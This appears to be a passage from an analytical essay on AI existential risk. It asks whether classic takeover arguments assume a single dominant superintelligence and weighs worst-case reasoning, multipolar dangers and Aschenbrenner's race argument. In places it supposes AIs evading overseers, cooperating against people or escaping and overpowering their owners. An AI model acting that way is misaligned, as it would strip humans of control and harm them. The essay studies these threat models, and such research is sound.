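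This argument still has much in common with the early texts. It doesn't require a local takeoff, because no project has to outgrow the others, but people still face an opponent with a decisive advantage. If the coalition held together after winning, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require a single mind. If the coalition broke up, humans might still be powerless while the AIs fought over what was left.

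Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a competitive world would not save anyone. Even if crude AI doubled the world economy over four years before the dangerous kind arrived, he wrote, "EVERYONE STILL DIES." He also considered a case in which dozens of companies advanced together through many small innovations, and thought the result would be the same. But he didn't explain there how several comparable AIs would kill everyone, saying only that he might be able to discuss that case later.

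When Yudkowsky did give a mechanism, he went back to a single AI. He argued that if one group sensibly held back an AI that could transform the world, and others had similar technology, someone else would eventually build one that took off completely. Competition is dangerous here because it gives more people a chance to make the fatal mistake. The AIs do not have to cooperate, but the one that escapes still has to outgrow the rest. In 2008 he had briefly allowed for something closer to a joint takeover by many unfriendly AIs.

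### Whether everything depends on one event

Critics of the older argument have focused on its assumption of sudden change. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the hypothesis that highly capable AI will emerge suddenly from the hypothesis that its arrival will have an explosive aftermath. Earlier writers often failed to distinguish the two, so it was easy to assume that both were true or both were false. Garfinkel considers sudden emergence the less likely of the two. If AI develops gradually, people may have ample time to deal with its dangers, and the case for urgent work on an explosion becomes weaker.

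His distinction also helps people who are worried about AI. AI could arrive gradually and still have an explosive aftermath, which could involve the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for roughly this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Suppose AI research effort one day equals human research effort. If human effort then grew by 4 per cent a year and AI effort grew 500 times as fast, or by 2,000 per cent, total research effort would be 11 times as large within a year. Discoveries would increase less where experiments are slow or expensive, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

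AI could be dangerous by speeding up technological change, even if no project pulls ahead of the others. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) illustrates the danger by imagining the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think and argue at the usual pace, so they make worse decisions.

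MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call an "all or nothing" view, which is common among people who expect superintelligence. They cite Yudkowsky as an example. On that view, everything depends on solving *alignment*, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. If people fail, they permanently lose control of the future, and if they succeed, aligned AI solves all their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the risk of an AI takeover seriously but list it beside several others, including a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and disputes over the rights of digital minds or the resources of space. Some of these problems may arrive before any aligned superintelligence can help solve them.

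Someone could expect many AIs and still hold the all-or-nothing view of outcomes, for instance because they think every company would use the same faulty training method. But the view is easier to hold if one AI's goals will determine the outcome. With several comparable AIs, some might be aligned and others not, and people could end up with part of what they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse also treat the number of powerful actors as something people can influence. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

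### A conclusion can outlive its argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have relied on a lone dominant agent in their arguments, even though people can argue for AI risk without one. Suppose a jury convicts a man because a witness claims to have seen him at the scene. The witness later admits to lying, but the police find the man's fingerprints on the weapon. The verdict was correct, and the fingerprints are a good reason to uphold it, but the jury reached it by relying on the witness.

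Bostrom's main argument for catastrophe in *Superintelligence* starts from the premise that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. A reader who rejects that premise can't repair the argument by pointing to Christiano's, which has different steps and needs different evidence. But Bostrom also made arguments that didn't use the premise. His 2002 account of single-minded competitors driving out the "hobbyists" requires many rivals and no leader, as do several of the dangers in his chapter on multipolar outcomes.

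Yudkowsky did not have to assume a single dominant AI to argue that machines much more capable than people could be deadly, and his brief remarks on an AI "tribe" already allowed for several. His local plan did require one, because a friendly AI with many equals might not be able to protect people from them. A later argument that many AIs are dangerous therefore supports his warning but not his plan.

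Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating flaws in the classic arguments as a refutation of the newer ones. If Garfinkel is right that the classic arguments conflated separate hypotheses, they were weaker than they seemed. But Sotala and Christiano could still be right, because an AI could gain a major advantage, or an economy could fill with badly directed AIs, without a sudden arrival. Replacing the older argument with the new ones does not justify keeping the same level of confidence, though. Kokotajlo's 30 per cent was an estimate for one particular route to domination, and he withdrew the argument behind it.

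## Is assuming a lone dominant agent the cautious choice?

A planner can doubt that one AI will ever dominate the world and still plan as if one will. Two arguments could justify this. A lone dominant agent might be the worst case, so a plan that handles it would also handle any other case. Or it might be the simplest case, which researchers should solve before trying harder ones.

### The worst case

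People who treat the lone dominant agent as a worst case borrow the idea from computer security. *AI safety mindset*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, compares a bridge builder, who only needs to find one design that stands up, with a security designer, whose design must survive every attack an intelligent opponent can think of.

The article describes a builder who locks a program inside a fortress. The program compares whatever a user types with a stored 20-character password and answers only "Yep" or "Nope". The builder has a mathematical proof that it can give no other answer. But the program checks one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so "Nope" takes slightly longer when the first character is right. An attacker who measures this delay can work out the password one character at a time. If the password is 20 lower-case letters, there are about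 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities but only 520 single-letter guesses, though the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times to detect the delay. The builder considers this attack too far-fetched to worry about, but an opponent looking for flaws will use a far-fetched one as readily as an obvious one.

A superintelligent AI with bad goals would be an opponent of this kind. Arbital therefore proposes asking whether an AI would hurt people if it were omniscient and omnipotent, much the same test as in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The test applies even if the AI will never gain such powers, just as NASA would reject software that would crash a space probe if seven planets lined up, even if they were never going to line up during the mission.

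This is a good reason to assume that an AI will be powerful, but it doesn't show that there will be only one. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for worst-case thinking that people often confuse. If an AI is trying to get past its overseers, blocking half of its strategies achieves little, because it will use the other half. But the training process isn't trying to hurt anyone, so if half of the models it might produce are safe, there is an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris says he had confused these two cases himself.

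The number of AIs resembles the second case, because no opponent decides how many companies will build a superintelligence or how far apart they will finish. Those outcomes depend on things like money, chips and how well companies keep secrets, so it matters how likely a single winner is. An AI might try to destroy its rivals, but it would have to be well ahead of them to succeed.

Yudkowsky's own account of security gives another reason to doubt that assuming a lone dominant agent is cautious. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) describes a programmer who encrypts a file of passwords in case someone steals it. But the computer has to store the key somewhere, and an attacker may steal that too. A better designer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which nobody can practically unscramble, so the computer holds no passwords to steal. One character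 calls this way of thinking "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions". The belief that there will be only one superintelligence is such an assumption, and a designer who thought this way would want a plan that worked whether or not it was true.

Worst-case assumptions can also make a solution more general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works against such an eavesdropper also works against one who reads only a few. The same reasoning would justify assuming a lone dominant agent if every plan that worked for one AI also worked for many. A method for giving an AI good goals might work in both cases, but a plan that relies on the first friendly AI to protect everyone wouldn't, because that AI might have equals.

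Some people hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, but defenders of the single-agent assumption reasonably reply that the AIs might cooperate against people. Arbital expresses doubt that superintelligences would remain stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, where each betrays the other although both would do better by cooperating. Researchers have shown formally how some programs can cooperate even when they meet only once. If all the AIs cooperated against people, people would in effect face a single opponent. A plan for one dominant AI might still be the right one in that case, but it wouldn't help if the AIs fought one another.

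Shlegeris also gives a reason to work on a bad case even if it is unlikely. Suppose humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as people do more safety work. An extra month of work then raises that chance about 25 times as much when it is 50 per cent as when it is 1 or 99 per cent. Now suppose a lone dominant agent has a 10 per cent chance of arising, and people have a 50 per cent chance of surviving it but a 99 per cent chance of surviving a world of many AIs. Work on the lone agent would be nearly three times as valuable, although the other world is nine times as likely. If people had only a 50 per cent chance of surviving many AIs, work on that world would be nine times as valuable. The argument therefore favours work on the lone agent only if survival in a world of many AIs is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

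### The simplest case

The defence based on simplicity doesn't require the scenario to be dangerous or likely. In a post about its approach, MIRI says it looks for problems that nobody could solve even if the challenge were far simpler. One example is how to program a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. MIRI's researchers did not know how to do this. The computer would need a model of the world in which it could identify carbon atoms, even after it learned that atoms are made of smaller particles.

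Chess provides a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because one move does not follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that could play perfectly by searching every legal sequence of moves. No real computer could finish that search, and the computer Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later. But the article *unbounded analysis*, which discusses this method, points out that Shannon had explained what a chess program has to do. A faster computer would have been of little use to someone who didn't know that.

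MIRI names two main simplifications, and a single dominant AI is not one of them. It assumes that the first machine smarter than people will be new software rather than a copied brain, and it limits itself to technical work, leaving the politics to others. It also declines to make strong claims about how quickly AI would become superintelligent.

A single dominant agent can still enter the analysis through other simplifications. *Unbounded analysis* describes agents that can fully simulate their surroundings, and notes that an agent must be larger than any other agent it simulates exactly. Two agents can't each be larger than the other, so an agent that can simulate everything around it has no equal there. A researcher might adopt this simplification to avoid the problems of limited computing power and unintentionally remove every serious rival from the analysis.

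Whether leaving out rival AIs matters depends on the result. If nobody can make one AI pursue one simple goal, it would be rash to expect success with a hundred AIs and a hundred owners. But success with one AI doesn't show how a hundred would behave together. *Unbounded analysis* warns that researchers can simplify away what they wanted to understand, and that one sign of this is a paper that is "too easy to write". Its remedy is to say exactly what the simplification removed and require the next solution to include it, which in this case means including the rivals.

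In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger accept that it may be simpler to start with one person or institution giving tasks to one AI, as they say much of the technical research on AI safety has done. But they argue that this arrangement would probably not last. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and the AI's creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build their own versions. A defender of this assumption could answer that a truly dominant AI, or its owner, would prevent all this, which may be right, but only for an AI that is already dominant.

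The two defences can support the same assumption. A commenter on Shlegeris's post observes that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one. The only simpler assumption is the best case, in which the problem never comes up. An eavesdropper who reads every message is both easy to describe and hard to defeat. A single all-powerful AI is similar if the question is whether people can control it. But assuming there is only one AI becomes the best case if the question is how AIs might harm people by competing with one another.

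### The cost of preparing for the wrong world

Even an unlikely scenario can be worth preparing for. Suppose that preparing for a lone dominant agent gains G if one arises and does harm D if none does, compared with not preparing. If p is the chance that one arises, preparing pays when

pG > (1 − p)D, or equivalently p > D/(G + D).

With G fixed at 100, the result depends heavily on D:

| Harm if no dominant agent arises (D) | Preparing pays if p is above |
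|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |

Someone who gives a lone dominant agent a 10 per cent chance should therefore prepare if D is 1, for an average gain of about 9, but not if D is 50, because preparing would then bring an average loss of 35.

Human survival can be part of D as well as G, which weakens one possible defence of the assumption, that G is so large that almost any probability is enough. If a policy cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points in a world with one dominant AI and raises it by 2 points in a world with many, it lowers the overall risk only when p is above 17 per cent. Raising the stakes in both worlds by the same factor doesn't change that threshold.

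D also varies by policy. Designing an AI that would stay friendly even with absolute power could help whether or not one AI comes to dominate, so its D may be small. Bringing every AI project under one authority could do great harm if no single project was going to dominate anyway. A person could therefore reasonably support the first policy and oppose the second, using the same estimate of how likely a single dominant AI is.

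Even a harmless precaution uses time that people could spend on something else. Schneier (2015), in *Mickens on Security*, quotes the computer scientist James Mickens complaining that security researchers write fantastically elaborate accounts of possible attacks. Mickens thinks most people need only ask whether their opponent is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. If it isn't, a good password and some care with strange emails will probably be enough.

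A commenter on Arbital who was working on AI control makes a more serious version of this point. In ordinary security, the choice is usually between doing extra work and risking an attack. In AI, the commenter saw a choice between two kinds of failure. A method might make AI 100 times as expensive to run, so that nobody used it, or it might have a subtle flaw that only the security mindset would reveal. Suppose the first kind of failure has a 20 per cent chance and the second a 5 per cent chance, and a year of work would halve either. Working on the first would reduce the chance of failure by 10 percentage points, and working on the second would reduce it by 2.5.

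The commenter thought that attempts to justify MIRI's priorities relied mostly on claims about future progress in AI that seemed implausible, especially a fast takeoff. If so, the case for the precaution depended on the forecast. People can ignore the odds when a precaution takes almost no effort, but when time is short they have to compare dangers, which requires estimating how likely each one is.

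### Dangers that need more than one AI

Preparing only for a lone dominant agent would be especially harmful if the greatest dangers came from interactions between AIs. Two programs can cause trouble together even when each does exactly what its owner asked. Suppose one shop's program always charges 30 per cent more than its rival, and the rival's program always charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 1.287, so a £10 book will cost more than £1,500 after 20 rounds. Neither program has a mistaken or malicious goal, and testing either one alone might not reveal the problem.

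Critch and Krueger give the real example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms contributed to a sharp fall in the American stock market. They worry that if AI made such programs much more capable, the effects could be much larger and harder to foresee. They also cite the First World War, when military leaders knew too little about how to fight with the weapons they had. Powerful AI could similarly give many people new abilities before anyone knew how to use them safely together.

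An optimistic reply is that if researchers first learn to make one AI obey one owner, people may be able to handle the rest through agreements. In 1973 scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, and only 14 years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict them. But if AI made the world change ten times as fast, 14 years' worth of change would take only 17 months. Governments might also find it harder to agree about a technology that each wanted for its own defence.

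Critch and Krueger don't claim to know whether people will manage this, but they argue that it is wise to study the problems of many owners and many AIs in technical detail before those problems arise. Their argument is precautionary, like Yudkowsky's, but it recommends preparing for many AIs.

Some dangers from competition have no single culprit. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, compares them with the effects of the combustion engine, which made suburban sprawl and fast-moving tank warfare possible. It would be hard to blame either on one careless inventor. For example, AI might help one country find another's nuclear submarines and so make both more afraid of a first strike. A company racing its rivals might give up safety, privacy or anything else that slowed it down.

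Dafoe writes that people who expect a machine to gain a decisive advantage have reason to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, and to help them work safely. People who expect the danger to come from many systems have more reason to study institutions, war and trade. Dafoe thinks both views may be partly right and recommends a varied portfolio of research. That is a sensible answer to uncertainty about p, though he admits it makes setting priorities harder.

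### Using the assumption to justify a race

The belief that someone will win can also lead people to race. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its democratic allies must therefore stay ahead of China. His dominant agent is a state or alliance that controls superintelligent AI, not an AI acting alone.

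Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the lopsided result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive.

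Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so its defeat shows little about how a nuclear power would fare. Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome nuclear deterrence as well, perhaps by finding hidden submarines or sending millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports several objections to such arguments. New weapons may need slow experiments and large amounts of power, armies may struggle to adopt them, and rivals may steal the secrets. A country under attack might also manage to launch a few missiles.

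Aschenbrenner says outright that superintelligence will bring this advantage, so he is making a forecast. But he treats an all-out Chinese programme as a conservative assumption. He thinks the United States should plan for one even though the Chinese government might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation. He considers an international treaty on safety "fanciful", because either side would be too tempted to break it and race ahead.

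Hanson warned in 2008 that expecting a single winner could itself cause a conflict. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, raise a similar worry about Aschenbrenner's argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, his premise that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and conclude that this makes racing dangerous. China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before anyone built superintelligence. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought they could still win.

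The second danger they describe is that the winner would lose control of its AI. They argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely quickly, because otherwise other countries could keep up. But theorists expect the risk of losing control to be greatest when AI improves rapidly, and an AI that could defeat China's army could presumably defeat its owner's. The third danger is that whoever controlled the AI could use it to overrule a democracy at home.

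Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose that each country gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 5, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. If the dangers reduce that payoff to 3, it does better by holding back as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. Inspections can help by giving each side reason to believe that the other will hold back.

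Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few connections with the rest of the economy. That is doubtful, since the companies that train the most capable models also sell them for everyday work. But their other arguments still affect the calculation about preparing, because if racing makes the outcome worse even when the premise is true, G is negative, and no probability of a single winner can justify racing.

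Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a lead would make people safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on safety and still be 18 months ahead. If it were two months ahead, the same pause would leave it four months behind. This is persuasive if China would race anyway, but much less so if China would race because of the American effort to gain a lead.

Other defenders can point out that expecting a single dominant AI isn't necessarily a reason to race. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence would dominate everyone, including its makers, should want nobody to build it. Arbital recommends never having to face a superhuman opponent, on the principle that "The winning move is not to play." To favour racing, someone must also believe that the winning developer could control the AI it had built.

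The assumption can still affect people who are less cautious than the writers who made it. Pimpale writes that decisive advantage is often an unstated assumption in AI policy and attributes much of this to Aschenbrenner's essay. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay publicly, and President Trump's AI Action Plan described a race for "global dominance" in AI. This doesn't show that the essay changed the policy, because governments have often raced for new technology without any theory of superintelligence. But a planner who adopts an assumption partly for its effect on others, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, also has to consider how it might influence policymakers.

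### Is the cautious reading a later rescue?

A critic might suspect that believers in a single dominant AI first predicted it, and began calling it a cautious or simplifying assumption only after they saw several companies stay close in capability.

The dates show that part of this charge is wrong. Yudkowsky called an extremely powerful AI emerging from a very rapid takeoff the conservative assumption in 2001, more than twenty years before today's leading companies were competing with language models. He can't have invented the precaution to explain away evidence that didn't yet exist. But in his 2008 chapter he again described sudden jumps as likely, as well as describing the assumption of them as a precaution, so nobody can now say that he offered only a precaution.

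The charge is stronger against the claim that assuming *one* AI is cautious. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed a single AI as the non-conservative assumption and many AIs as the conservative one. His later caution about first-mover effects comes closer to supporting the claim, but it mainly concerned a hostile AI's power to overcome people before they could respond. He also optimistically assumed that a friendly first AI would protect everyone afterwards.

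There is even less early evidence that writers assumed a lone dominant agent to simplify the problem. Bostrom noted in 2014 that a world with several powers would be more complicated to analyse, but he didn't give this as his reason for concentrating on one AI. MIRI defended simplified problems at length but didn't list the absence of rivals among its simplifications. In 2020 Critch and Krueger suggested that people might start with one AI because it was simpler, but they were arguing that researchers should go further. The view that the lone agent was a deliberate simplification therefore seems to be largely a later interpretation.

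A defence first offered after a prediction fails can still be sound. If someone predicts that his house will burn down this year and it doesn't, he may be rewriting his own history when he then says he was right to buy insurance. The insurance may still have been a sensible purchase, depending on its price and the risk of fire. His defence becomes dishonest if he keeps asking his neighbours to leave their homes as though the fire were still certain.

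### What the assumption's history can show

Another criticism is that the idea's origins determined which problems people studied. Bostrom and Hanson were discussing it on a small mailing list of futurists in 1998, long before large language models became the leading approach to AI. Pimpale writes that Yudkowsky and others at first doubted deep learning and thought explicit programming was more promising. An explicitly programmed AI would not need lengthy training, so people could more easily imagine it redesigning itself within hours. Systems like today's take much longer to train, which makes it more likely that several projects would advance together.

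This history can explain why some questions received much more attention than others. Researchers find problems mainly in the cases they study, so the focus on a single owner and a single AI may have left gaps in what we know about other cases. The small amount of work on many AIs is not evidence that they are safe.

The history of an idea can also weaken evidence for it that once seemed strong. If people expected a sudden takeoff because they expected hand-written AI, that reason became much weaker when neural networks succeeded. And if a hundred researchers all learned to expect a single winner from the same two or three authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

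Whatever led early writers to focus on a single dominant AI, one could still emerge. It could pull ahead of the rest for reasons that nobody on the mailing list considered. For example, it might be able to do its own research, and its makers might keep that ability secret. To learn whether a single AI will pull ahead, people have to study how AI improves and how quickly rivals catch up.
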